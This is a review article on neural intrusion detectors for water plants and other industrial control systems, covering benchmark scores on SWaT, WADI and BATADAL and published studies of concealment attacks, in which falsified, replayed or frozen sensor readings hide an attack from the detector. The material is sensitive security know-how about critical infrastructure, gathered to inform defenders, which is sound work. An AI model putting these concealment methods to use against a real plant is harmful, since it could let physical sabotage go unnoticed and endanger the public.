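# Deep-learning intrusion detection in cyber-physical systems: how it can be deceived and whether operators can trust it

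## How does a neural network detect an attack on a physical plant?

A cyber-physical system (CPS) is a physical process that networked computers measure and control. Water works, power grids and factories run on a type of CPS called an industrial control system (ICS). Engineers call the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment operational technology (OT), as opposed to office IT. An intrusion detection system monitors such an installation for signs of an attack and alerts its operators. Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 609 papers that propose intrusion detection systems for industry, most of which use machine learning. They counted 28 papers up to 2012 and 130 in 2021 alone.

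Industrial equipment stays in service for up to 30 years, and much of it has too little processing power for encryption or authentication. Intrusion detection is appealing partly because an owner who cannot replace this equipment can still attach a passive monitor to it.

### The parts of a plant and the place of the detector

Sensors measure the physical process, such as the level of a tank or the flow through a pipe. Actuators, mostly valves and pumps, change the process. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that reads the sensors, runs a control program and sends commands to the actuators. The PLCs send data to a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which operators use to monitor the process and change its settings. A database called the historian stores the readings.

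*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, sorts these parts into levels and lists uses of AI at each. Some modern PLCs can run a light, pre-trained model that looks for anomalies locally. Larger models use data from the SCADA system or the historian, and most research places the detector there. The detector consists of a neural network and a decision rule that turns the network's output into a verdict of "under attack" or "safe".

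A detector at the SCADA level monitors the water in the tank only through readings that a PLC sends over a network, and an attacker who controls part of that network can change those readings. The Stuxnet malware slowed nuclear centrifuges while spoofing the sensor readings that reached the monitoring system.

### Process, traffic, signatures and rules

A process-based detector reads sensor and actuator values, while a traffic-based detector reads features of network packets or flows, such as source, destination, length and the command inside. An unauthorised device that communicates with a PLC shows up in the traffic before the plant is affected. A process-based detector picks up the physical consequence of an attack, whatever route the attack took. The two research communities have little contact. In Lamberts and colleagues' citation network, 102 papers used public process data, 81 used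 public network data and only 19 used both.

Older tools work from signatures, which are stored descriptions of known attacks. Their main weakness, according to *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), is that they cannot recognise new attacks. A neural network trained on labelled examples of attacks has a milder form of this weakness, since its accuracy drops on traffic patterns absent from its training data. It also needs recordings of the plant under attack, which few owners of safety-critical plants will provide. Many industrial detectors therefore learn from normal operation alone and flag departures from it.

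A rule checker (or invariant checker) also starts from normal operation, and raises an alarm when a fixed relation between sensors and actuators fails to hold. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from a set of 23 rules for a water treatment testbed in Singapore. One rule requires that if the first tank's level is at or below 500 mm, the inlet valve is open 12 seconds later. An operator can read such a rule and see at once why it raised an alarm. But the checker covers only relations that somebody has written down or that a program has extracted from records of normal operation. A neural detector extends the idea to relations too numerous or too loose to write as rules, but an operator can't read what it has learned the way they can read a rule.

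### A reconstruction-based detector, step by step

In the most studied design, a network is trained to reproduce the readings it receives. The network is usually an autoencoder, whose output has the same form as the current set of readings. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) describes this design in detail and uses an open-source version as its test case.

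Engineers first record the plant's readings during a period when, as far as they know, nobody attacked it. They scale the readings to a common range and adjust the network's parameters until its output matches the readings as closely as possible. A narrow middle layer usually stops the network from simply copying its input, so a good match depends on regularities in the data, such as a tank's level rising while the inlet valve is open and the pump is off. The network fails to accurately reproduce readings that break those regularities.

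The size of the mistake is the reconstruction error. For n sensors, with x_i the reading of sensor i and x̂_i its reproduction, the detector takes the mean squared error:

E = (1/n) · Σ (x_i − x̂_i)²

It then compares E with a threshold. In the version that Erba and colleagues used, the threshold is the 99.5th percentile of the error on the training data, so one in 200 normal training moments exceeds it. *PhaseNet++* (2026), a recent detector of the same family, uses the 99th percentile of the scores on separate validation data. Designers have to choose the threshold because the physics of the plant does not determine it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms.

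Suppose a plant has three sensors, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and an alarm threshold of 0.001. The network reconstructs the readings (0.50, 0.40, 0.70) as (0.52, 0.41, 0.69). The differences are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. Their squares add up to 0.0006, and dividing by three gives an error of 0.0002, which is too low to raise an alarm. Now the third sensor reads 0.90 while the other two stay the same, and the network returns (0.52, 0.41, 0.78). The third difference alone adds 0.0144 to the sum, and the error is about 0.005, five times the threshold. A reading of 0.90 may be normal for that sensor at other times, but the network could not reproduce it alongside 0.50 and 0.40.

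A single noisy moment can also push the error up, so the detector averages E over a time window and raises the alarm only if the average exceeds the threshold. With a window of 60 one-second readings, one second at 0.005 and 59 at 0.0002 give an average near 0.0003, and in this example it takes eleven seconds at 0.005 to set off the alarm. Averaging over sensors has a similar effect. If the plant had 82 sensors instead of three, and the other 81 contributed an average of 0.0002 each, the same deviation in one sensor would give an error below 0.0004. In practice the engineers would fit the threshold to that plant's own errors, but a fault in one instrument still changes the average less when there are more instruments.

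Prediction-based detectors replace the question "can the network reproduce this?" with "did the network forecast this?". The usual choice is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information forward from earlier time steps. The one that Jia and colleagues rebuilt takes the last 12 seconds of the treatment plant's data and predicts the next state. For each sensor the detector computes d, the predicted value minus the actual one, and keeps two running totals, called cumulative sums. The upper one is

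S_high(t) = max(0, S_high(t−1) + d(t) − c)

where c is a small allowance for ordinary error. The lower sum mirrors it and collects negative differences. An alarm follows when either sum passes its limit. The method suits slow manipulation. If a level sensor reads above its prediction by just 0.1 more than the allowance, second after second, the lower sum reaches −2 after twenty seconds, and −2 was the limit for the first tank's level sensor. Jia and colleagues, however, set these limits by looking at labelled attack data and taking the lowest peak that marked an attack. A plant that has never recorded an attack cannot tune its detector that way, and scores that depend on such tuning will tend to look better than what an owner would get.

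### The testbeds, and what the scores mean

Three datasets recur in this research. The first comes from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), the Singapore plant that the rules above come from. The plant was designed with engineers from the national water agency and purifies about five gallons a minute in six stages, each under its own PLC. The most used release of its data covers seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks, recorded every second. The second comes from Water Distribution (WADI), a system at the same university that moves water from supply tanks through elevated reservoirs to consumer tanks. Its data cover 14 normal days and two days with 15 attacks. The third, BATADAL, comes from a detection contest held in 2016 and 2017. It simulates a water distribution network with 43 variables and includes a year of normal operation and 14 attacks.

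Researchers score a detector moment by moment. Recall is the share of attack moments that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that fall on real attack moments, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal moments that it flags wrongly. Before anyone tried to deceive it, the autoencoder detector in Erba and colleagues reached these values:

| Data | Averaging window | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
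|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL (simulated) | 45 minutes | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| WADI (82 sensors) | 60 seconds | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.01 |

The detector missed 40% of attack moments in the simulation and 32% on the real testbed, WADI, where nearly a quarter of the moments it flagged were false alarms. Erba and colleagues describe this performance as in line with the state of the art at the time.

A detector with a recall of 0.60 may have flagged every attack late, or caught some completely and missed others, so the figure does not show what share of the attacks it detected. Lamberts and colleagues point out that attacks on SWaT can last for hours and that their effects can outlast them, so an attack could reasonably count as detected if the alarm comes at any point during it.

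A false-positive rate that looks small can still produce many false alarms. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, calculates that a detector that decides every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, would raise about 29 false alarms a day at a rate of 0.01 and about three at a rate of 0.001. Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common attacks are in the test data. Attacks make up 12% of the SWaT test data and 6% of the WADI test data in the versions that *GT-PSSM* (2026) used, far more than would occur in any working plant.

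### How well do benchmark scores carry over?

Published results often combine recall and precision into the F1 score, their harmonic mean. Erba and colleagues' figures give an F1 score of about 0.72 on both datasets. The review *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025) lists methods with F1 scores above 0.97 on both SWaT and WADI. But *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI for its own method, and the WADI score was still the highest among the methods it compared.

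Some of this spread probably comes from the scoring. Under a common practice called point adjustment, if a detector flags any moment of an attack, every moment of that attack counts as detected. This greatly raises recall when attacks are long. *PhaseNet++* does not use it. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the ranking of detectors can change substantially with the metric and the evaluation protocol, so a score of 0.97 is hard to interpret without knowing the protocol.

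Researchers also clean the data in ways that a plant operator could not. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) leaves SWaT's chemical analysers out of detector training because their baseline shifted by up to 18 standard deviations between records, and *GT-PSSM* drops one analyser and one pump because their normal behaviour differs between the training and test data. These choices are defensible in an experiment, but instruments also drift in real plants, and an operator who excluded every instrument that drifts would leave them unmonitored. CISA lists model drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data, among the known risks of AI in OT.

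Little evidence comes from plants that were not built for security research, which *A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research* (2026) attributes to safety, confidentiality and operational constraints. The existing evidence is discouraging. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) reports that methods that did well on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant, gave "only very poor results" in preliminary tests on a real distillation plant. In a larger comparison summarised by Blakely, Hartung and colleagues (2026) ran thirty methods on the same simulator and on two pilot plants. Scores on the pilot plants were far below those usually published for the simulator, and no method was consistently best. Both studies tested the detection of ordinary process faults rather than attacks.

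In his own experiment, Blakely tested 11 detectors on attacks. He applied one recipe of disturbances to recorded data from the Tennessee Eastman simulator and from a sodium test loop with 143 channels. The disturbances stayed within each instrument's permitted range, so a simple limit alarm would not catch them. The neural detectors were an autoencoder and an LSTM forecaster, both described above. The classical detectors included principal component analysis, a linear method that process engineers have used for decades. The table gives the share of disturbed moments that the best detector of each family flagged at a false-positive rate of 0.001.

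| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Small setpoint changes, as if by an operator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Linked sensors moved together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Gradual loss of sensor precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
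| Replay of earlier readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

In the move to the plant, the classical detectors missed one disturbance they had previously detected, while the neural detectors missed nearly all of theirs. The ranking of the 11 detectors carried over better than their scores, with about 22% of pairs swapping places at this alarm rate. A benchmark may therefore give a weak indication of which detector is better and almost no indication of how often it will raise an alarm in a given plant.

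These results do not establish that neural detectors fail in plants. Blakely tested only one real facility, which was almost always in steady state. He expects the ranking to reverse in a plant that often starts up, shuts down or changes product, but he has no data on this. He gave every detector one fixed configuration, without tuning the neural ones, and compared the best of four classical detectors with the best of two neural ones. The simulator and the test loop also run different processes, so the comparison cannot establish that simulation itself caused the drop. Still, a plant owner has no good reason to expect a detector to match its benchmark score in their own plant.

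### Inputs made to deceive

None of the disturbances in that experiment responded to the detector. An attacker who takes the detector into account can do more. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model misjudges it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, studied the problem in image recognition and introduced the simplest way to produce one, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

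x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y the correct answer, θ the model's parameters and J the loss, which training minimizes. The sign of each entry in the gradient of J with respect to x shows whether slightly increasing that element of the input would raise or lower the loss. The method uses only these signs and needs only one step, which moves every element by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. It brought a simple classifier to an error rate of 99.9% on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.25.

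Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. Suppose a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds the results, and the weights have an average size of m. If an attacker shifts every input by ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, the sum rises by ε·m·n. With ε at 0.01 and m at 0.5, the sum rises by 0.015 for three sensors and by 0.41 for 82, although no reading moves by more than a hundredth of its range. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less because its contributions mostly cancel, so a detector that copes well with noisy sensors may still be easy to deceive.

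The formula needs a small change for detectors, because they classify readings by the gap between the actual values and the network's output. Jia and colleagues add the step to widen the gap and cause a false alarm, and subtract it to narrow the gap so that an attack in progress passes as normal operation (a concealment attack).

An attacker needs the model to compute the gradient that FGSM uses. A white-box attacker knows the detector's model and parameters, including the exact thresholds in Erba and colleagues' definition. Jia and colleagues assume an insider with such knowledge. A black-box attacker, who lacks it, can often send trial inputs in other fields and study the outputs, but in a plant each trial might set off the alarm. Erba and colleagues therefore assume a black-box attacker who sends no trial inputs and knows only that the detector uses deep learning. Keeping the parameters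 secret gives the defender only limited protection, because earlier findings recounted by Goodfellow and colleagues show that models with different architectures or different training data often misclassify the same adversarial example.

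## How can false sensor readings hide an attack?

An attacker who damages a plant by opening the wrong valve or stopping a pump also changes its sensor readings, but can hide the change by falsifying the readings on their way to the detector. In the earlier example with three sensors, a reading of 0.90 from the third raised the error above the alarm threshold. Suppose an attacker caused that reading, also controls the connection that carries it, and reports 0.71 instead. The network receives (0.50, 0.40, 0.71) and returns (0.52, 0.41, 0.70), which gives an error of 0.0002. No alarm sounds, although the true value is still 0.90 and the process remains in a harmful state.

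Erba and colleagues define this concealment problem formally. The detector correctly classifies the readings x as "under attack", and the attacker looks for changes δ such that it classifies x + δ as "safe". For a reconstruction-based detector, this means bringing

E = (1/n) · Σ (x_i + δ_i − x̂_i)²

below the threshold, where x̂_i is now the network's reproduction of the altered readings. For every sensor outside the attacker's control, δ_i must be zero.

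The formula doesn't require the changes to be small. In image recognition, an adversarial change usually has to be too small for a person to notice, but replacing 0.90 with 0.71 shifts the reading by nearly a fifth of the sensor's range. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, point out that a person sees at once what a picture shows, while the meaning of one sensor value depends on the state of the whole plant. A false reading can therefore be far from the true value and still go unnoticed, as long as it fits the other readings.

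### Where the attacker changes the readings

A sensor sends its readings to a PLC, which passes them to the SCADA system and the detector. If an attacker falsifies the readings after they leave the PLC, the control program still receives the true values. The attacker must therefore cause damage by other means, such as sending malicious commands to the actuators, but can choose the false readings solely to keep the detector from raising an alarm. Erba and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, as do Zizzo and colleagues.

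A false value sent on the first link reaches both the PLC and the detector. The attacker has to find a value that makes the control program do damage and also looks normal to the detector, which is much harder than doing only one. Zizzo and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kravchik and Shabtai that required the attacker to do both against an autoencoder detector. The study found no effective attack, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and of the plant's future states. So most of the results below depend on the attacker's ability to send one value to the detector while the controller works with another.

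*Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) builds test cases of both kinds from SWaT data. In the cases it calls "split-view", the supervisory records look benign while the control-level records keep the attack values. Comparing the two sets of records can reveal the manipulation, but a detector that reads only the SCADA system or the historian cannot make that comparison.

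Jia and colleagues place their attacker between the sensors and the PLCs, though they expect the same results if the attacker were on the network that connects the PLCs. They altered recorded data rather than live readings from a running plant, so their experiment does not show how the PLCs would have reacted to the false values.

### Why a plant is harder to deceive than an image classifier

An attacker who breaks into one substation can falsify only the readings that pass through it, and all the others still reflect the true state of the process. This is more limiting than attacking an image classifier, where the attacker can often change any pixel. In a plant, each PLC controls one stage, and in a water network a pumping station may be kilometres from the reservoir.

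Physical correlations make this a serious obstacle. A constant tank level looks normal by itself but makes no sense while a pump is emptying the tank. Erba and colleagues call such a reading a contextual anomaly because it is abnormal only in combination with other readings. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, compare the problem to replaying old security camera footage of a public place, since anyone can check the weather in the footage against the weather outside.

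Actuator states are discrete. A pump is either on or off, so an attacker can't shift its status by a hundredth of its range, and other readings must match whichever status the attacker reports. If the false readings show that a pump is off, for example, its speed reading must be zero.

The attacker also has only a second to produce each false reading, because WADI reports new values every second. They cannot correct a value they have already sent, even if it makes a later one impossible to hide. They cannot safely rehearse on the live detector either.

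Prediction-based detectors complicate the attack because a false reading becomes part of the data from which the LSTM forecasts the next state, so every change the attacker makes also changes the target. Zizzo and colleagues plotted this effect for several attacks on SWaT and found that a step along the gradient reduced the error when the target stayed fixed, but often increased it once they updated the target. In one case, stepping in the opposite direction would have worked better. Because FGSM's single step is unreliable here, they had to use a method that searches for a suitable step size each time.

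### What the attacker knows

Erba and colleagues use a common scheme from adversarial machine learning that divides an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features (here, the sensor and actuator readings), the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. They treat the first two separately from the last two. An attacker may be able to read every value in the plant and know nothing about the detector, or the other way round.

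For access to the readings, they distinguish three situations. An unconstrained attacker reads and falsifies everything, for instance after taking over the SCADA system. A partially constrained attacker reads everything but falsifies only some values. A fully constrained attacker reads and falsifies only the values of, say, one substation. The main experiments differ a good deal in what they grant the attacker:

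| Attacker | Knowledge of the detector | Knowledge of the plant | Values altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erba and colleagues, white-box | Model, parameters and thresholds | Normal range of each reading | From two to all |
| Erba and colleagues, black-box | Only that it uses deep learning | Recordings of normal operation | From two to all |
| Zizzo and colleagues | Model, parameters and thresholds | How the plant will behave during the attack, apart from sensor noise | As few as possible |
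| Jia and colleagues | Model and parameters, plus pass or fail from the rule checker | Live readings | All sensors, with or without actuators |

Zizzo and colleagues acknowledge that needing an accurate model of the plant is a significant requirement for an attacker. They assume the attacker has one because an attacker who can only react to each reading as it arrives may make an early choice that ruins later ones.

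### Four sensors out of 82

Erba and colleagues compared three ways of producing false readings for the autoencoder detector. In the simplest, replay, the attacker records the plant in normal operation and sends those readings again at the same hour on a later day. This requires no computation and no knowledge of the detector.

The white-box attacker finds the reading that contributes most to the reconstruction error and tries other values from that sensor's normal range. The attacker then does the same with further readings until the error falls below the threshold or the attempts reach a set limit.

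The black-box attacker records normal traffic and trains an autoencoder on it. During the attack, the autoencoder converts the true, abnormal readings into ones that resemble normal operation, and the attacker forwards these to the SCADA system. The method works without querying the detector because any detector trained on the same plant has to learn the same regularities.

The table gives the detector's recall after each kind of manipulation. Without manipulation, recall was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI. Where the attacker controls a fixed number of sensors, Erba and colleagues chose the ones most useful to the attacker. In the rows for one PLC, the attacker controls whichever sensors are connected to it, which is more realistic but less favourable to the attacker.

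| Values under the attacker's control | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all 43 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL, 25 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| BATADAL, 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| BATADAL, one PLC | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI, all 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI, 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| WADI, 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| WADI, one PLC | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Replaying old readings for every sensor hides an attack almost completely, but replaying only some of them can expose it, because the old values contradict the current values from the other sensors. When the attacker replayed 25 of the 43 BATADAL variables, the detector flagged 94% of the attack moments, far more than if the attacker had left the readings alone.

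Replaying readings from only some sensors can still hide attacks, though an attacker can't be sure it will work. In experiments by Erba and colleagues, replaying four well-chosen sensors on WADI lowered recall from 0.68 to 0.44, and replaying the sensors of one PLC on BATADAL lowered it from 0.60 to 0.36. They conclude that replay fails when it covers less than 95% of the features, but given these drops, a defender shouldn't count on that.

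The white-box attacker lowered recall to 0.12 on WADI using only four of its 82 sensors, and did equally well with the sensors of a single PLC. On BATADAL, using four variables lowered recall to 0.35. The black-box attacker was usually less effective, but still lowered recall to 0.25 on BATADAL and 0.24 on WADI with a tenth of the normal recordings when it could alter every reading. A fully constrained attacker, who saw and altered only the readings of one PLC, reduced recall to 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI.

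These figures are still shares of moments, not of attacks. At a recall of 0.12, the detector flags about one attack moment in eight, so it could raise an alarm during most attacks or during only one or two.

Erba and colleagues also tested whether false readings made without knowledge of the autoencoder would deceive other designs. They built two more detectors, one using an LSTM and the other a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in the data, and applied the black-box method to all 43 BATADAL variables. Recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for the LSTM and from 0.67 to 0.18 for the convolutional network. Replacing one neural architecture with another therefore offers little protection against this attacker.

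Both methods were usually fast enough to alter readings in real time. On an ordinary laptop, the black-box method needed about 5 milliseconds for each set of WADI readings. The white-box search took 0.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so some searches would have finished too late for a plant that reports every second.

Finally, they installed the detector at the WADI testbed and trained it on 15 hours of normal operation. In a further seven hours without an attack, it raised two false alarms of ten minutes each. They then manipulated the plant's actuators in five ways. The detector noticed four of these attacks, but none when they used either method of concealment. This test confirms that the calculations can keep up with a running plant. It is weaker evidence for the attack as a whole, because the researchers simulated falsifying the readings instead of intercepting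 them on the network, and gave the attacker control of every sensor.

### Hiding an attack from start to finish

Zizzo and colleagues set the attacker a stricter goal, to prevent any alarm throughout an attack, and asked how many sensors the attacker would have to falsify. They trained an LSTM on SWaT's normal data and combined its prediction errors into running sums, much like the prediction-based detector described earlier. They too left out SWaT's drifting chemical instruments. To make the detector harder to fool, they then tuned its alarm limits using only stretches of normal data free from the after-effects of earlier attacks.

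SWaT's 36 attacks include two pairs that occur back to back, so the researchers counted each pair as one attack, for a total of 34. They tested one version of the detector that monitored only continuous readings, such as flows and levels, and one that also monitored pumps and valves.

| | Continuous readings only | Continuous and discrete |
|---|---|---|
| Values monitored | 12 | 26 |
| Attacks detected without concealment | 24 of 34 | 29 of 34 |
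| Detected attacks then hidden | 23 | 27 |
| Average number of values falsified | 2.87 | 3.74 |
| Hidden attacks that also deceived a retrained detector | 18 of 23 | 15 of 27 |

An attack with widespread effects is harder to hide. In the version with only continuous readings, hiding attacks that had triggered alarms on fewer than six sensors required 1.4 false sensors on average, and hiding those that had triggered alarms on six or more required 5.63.

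An attacker can silence an alarm on a sensor they do not control. One of the SWaT attacks, which aims to drain a tank too far, set off alarms on two level sensors and two flow sensors. The attacker silenced all four by falsifying only one of the level sensors. The LSTM uses each reading to forecast the others. The correlations between readings help it notice inconsistencies, but they also let a false level change the flow it predicts. The attacker chose false levels that moved the predicted flow towards the true, abnormal flow.

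Replay was again far less efficient. In the version that monitored all 26 values, replay required 10.26 false values on average and failed to hide six attacks. When the attacker could falsify only continuous readings, replay hid just two attacks, because the replayed flows and levels did not match the true states of the pumps and valves.

The last row of the table shows what happened when the researchers trained a new detector with the same data and architecture, then gave it the false readings prepared for the old one. About a fifth of the concealments failed in the first version and nearly half in the second. Most of those that still worked returned the detector's own forecast to it as the next reading, which keeps the error well below the alarm limit. The pure search stops as soon as the error is slightly below the limit, so a small change in the model can push it over again. Erba and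 colleagues saw a similar contrast in the attack they plotted. Their white-box search ended just under the limit, while their black-box method, which had no access to the limit, produced readings with almost no error.

This is somewhat reassuring for defenders. Knowing the exact parameters becomes less useful once those parameters change, and the attacker in this experiment knew more than a real one probably would. The few outright failures were also caused by random noise in the sensors the attacker had left alone, which the attacker could not know.

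### Evading the rule checker as well

Many plants already have simple rules in their PLCs. Neither of these studies included them, but Jia and colleagues did. Their attacker uses the FGSM step against the LSTM detector, changing sensor values by a fixed percentage and switching pump values fully from one state to another. The attacker aims to cause false alarms during normal operation and to prevent true ones during attacks.

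They report that the attack reduced the detectors' accuracy, the share of moments judged correctly, by over 50% on average. The largest reductions were 61 percentage points on SWaT and 39 on WADI. But accuracy counts missed attacks and false alarms together, and looking at them separately gives a different impression of what the attacker gained.

| Change to the data | SWaT recall | SWaT precision | SWaT accuracy | WADI recall | WADI precision | WADI accuracy |
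|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.96 | 89% | 0.70 | 0.62 | 71% |
| Sensors by 1% | 0.53 | 0.62 | 52% | 0.65 | 0.43 | 53% |
| Sensors by 10% | 0.58 | 0.65 | 49% | 0.67 | 0.42 | 50% |
| Sensors by 1%, and actuators | 0.50 | 0.52 | 52% | 0.96 | 0.34 | 33% |
| Sensors by 10%, and actuators | 0.84 | 0.12 | 29% | 0.95 | 0.33 | 32% |
| As above, adjusted to pass the rule checker | 0.76 | 0.14 | 40% | n/a | n/a | n/a |

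On SWaT, the strongest manipulation cut the detector's accuracy to 29%. The detector still flagged 84% of the attack moments, but 88% of its flags were false, which made it useless. On WADI, altering the actuators raised recall, the share of attack moments flagged, from 0.70 to about 0.95. One of the mildest changes, 1% on the sensors together with the actuators, hid the attack best, lowering recall on SWaT from 0.86 to 0.50.

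A flood of false alarms can also help an attacker, since operators may stop responding to them. But operators would still know that something is wrong, and Stuxnet-style secrecy depends on their believing that nothing is. Jia and colleagues' results are therefore much weaker evidence for concealment than those of Erba and Zizzo and their colleagues. The results are also harder to interpret, because Jia and colleagues recalculated which moments counted as attacks after altering the data, and they note that the larger changes may have pushed readings past the limit that defines an attack.

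At first, the rule checker caught 88% of the altered data on SWaT, and the accuracy of the defences rose back to 86%. Changes that follow the gradient don't take the rules into account, so they easily break them, for example by combining a low tank with a closed inlet valve. One rule, which links a chemical analyser to two pumps, accounted for 71% of the detected cases, while seven of the 23 rules were never triggered.

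The researchers then let the attacker search for combinations of actuator states that passed the rules, without changing the sensor values. The search used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates so far. The resulting data passed the rule checker and kept the detector's accuracy at 40%, but recall was 0.76, slightly below the original 0.86. The experiment shows that an attacker can disrupt a neural detector without breaking the rules, but it gives little evidence that an attacker can hide an attack from both the detector and the rule checker.

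The search also needs the rule checker to pass or fail each candidate, and in a live plant a fail could mean an alarm. Jia and colleagues assume an insider, who might have a copy of the rules to test against, but an outsider probably would not. They did not investigate whether the manipulation could be part of an attack that brings a plant down, and they had mixed success when they tried to train a defence on the altered data.

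### Do detectors learn the physics of the plant?

Erba and Tippenhauer tested designers' frequent claim that a detector learns how the plant works, using false readings that no working plant would produce. Their attacker doesn't know the plant's physics or the detector's thresholds, and prepares the false readings in advance from recordings. The crudest method replaces a sensor's readings with their long-term average, so that the sensor appears frozen. The other methods use random values with the right average and spread, or replay recorded readings.

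They applied these methods to four detectors from leading security conferences. None is a deep network, but all learn from data without a hand-written model of the plant.

| Detector | Data | Recall before | Frozen readings | Full replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD, which compares recent patterns in one sensor with its normal patterns | SWaT, one level sensor | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Rules extracted automatically from normal data | BATADAL | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
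| Linear forecast of one sensor with cumulative sums | BATADAL, one pressure sensor | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between normal and abnormal data | Simulated SWaT, three sensors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The first detector measures how far recent readings lie from the centre of the normal ones, so it can miss a sensor frozen at its average, which lies close to that centre. The extracted rules failed because many of them apply only when something changes, such as a pump switching on, and nothing changes in a frozen plant. Freezing four of the 43 BATADAL variables lowered recall to 0.01. Some of the rules also did not flag actuator states that don't exist, because no rule mentioned those states.

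The support vector machine resisted every type of false reading except replay. With two of its three sensors replayed, its recall was still 0.77. To find out why it resisted the others, Erba and Tippenhauer removed parts of its input. The original compares several sensors with each other and with their values 100 time steps later. Frozen readings reduced recall to 0 when the later values were removed, and every type of false reading did so when only one sensor was left. A version trained only on normal data resisted as well as the original, so the resistance came from combining relations across sensors with relations across time, not from seeing attacks in training.

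This result is useful, but it comes from a simulated plant with three sensors. Erba and Tippenhauer also had to rebuild two of the detectors from their published descriptions, and could not reproduce the rule-based detector's original performance on SWaT or WADI. Their attacker also did not try to adapt to the support vector machine. The autoencoder results show that a detector that considers many sensors together can resist crude partial replay but still fail against false readings designed to preserve the correlations between sensors.

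A detector's resistance also depends on the kind of manipulation. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) simulates an attacker who estimates a mathematical model of the plant from its data and uses it to hide the effects of an attack. In these simulations PASAD, the first detector in the table, was more robust than cumulative sums, particularly when the attacker's model was inaccurate or the sensors were noisy. PASAD could thus detect a more sophisticated deception than the frozen sensor it missed. To find out how well a detector resists false readings, a plant owner has to test it against several kinds, including very simple ones. Erba and Tippenhauer recommend adding such cases to the standard datasets, which mostly lack them.

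They also observe that a human operator would easily spot their false readings. A tank level that doesn't change for hours while pumps run would look strange to anyone who knows the plant. Replayed data are harder for a person to notice, at least until they contradict something the attacker can't alter.

### Would a real attacker do this?

In the 2022 position paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argue that actual attackers defeat machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore given adversarial examples low priority. The objection applies well to the attacks studied by Zizzo and colleagues and by Jia and colleagues, in which the attacker knows the detector's parameters and uses its gradient. Someone with that much access to the security system could probably find an easier way to stop an alarm, such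 as raising the threshold.

The objection applies less to concealment in general. Full replay was the most effective method in Erba and colleagues' experiments, and frozen readings defeated three of the four detectors in Erba and Tippenhauer's. Neither method uses gradients or knowledge of the detector. An attacker who takes over the SCADA system or the historian can falsify all the readings at once, and Erba and colleagues note that a software flaw in the machine running the detector would offer a similar opportunity. If real attackers prefer simple tactics, defenders should expect replayed and frozen readings.

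Stuxnet is the best-known example of a real attack that falsified readings. It came to light in 2010, years before the neural detectors discussed here, so its creators had none to deceive. The case shows that a capable attacker thought concealment worth the effort, but it is not evidence about adversarial examples. Researchers have since shown that similar deception is feasible in other systems. Erba and Tippenhauer describe malware by Garcia and colleagues (2017) that runs inside a PLC and sends operators false readings calculated from a model of the plant. That attack required detailed knowledge of the process, which the simpler methods do not need.

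Concealment helps an attacker more when the damage takes time. An alarm during the Stuxnet attack would have let the centrifuge operators intervene. An attacker who can burst a pipe within a minute has little need to keep the detector silent afterwards. For slow wear or repeated sabotage, the attacker must keep falsifying readings until the plant returns to normal. Erba and Tippenhauer found that some SWaT attacks became visible again because the falsification stopped before the plant had recovered.

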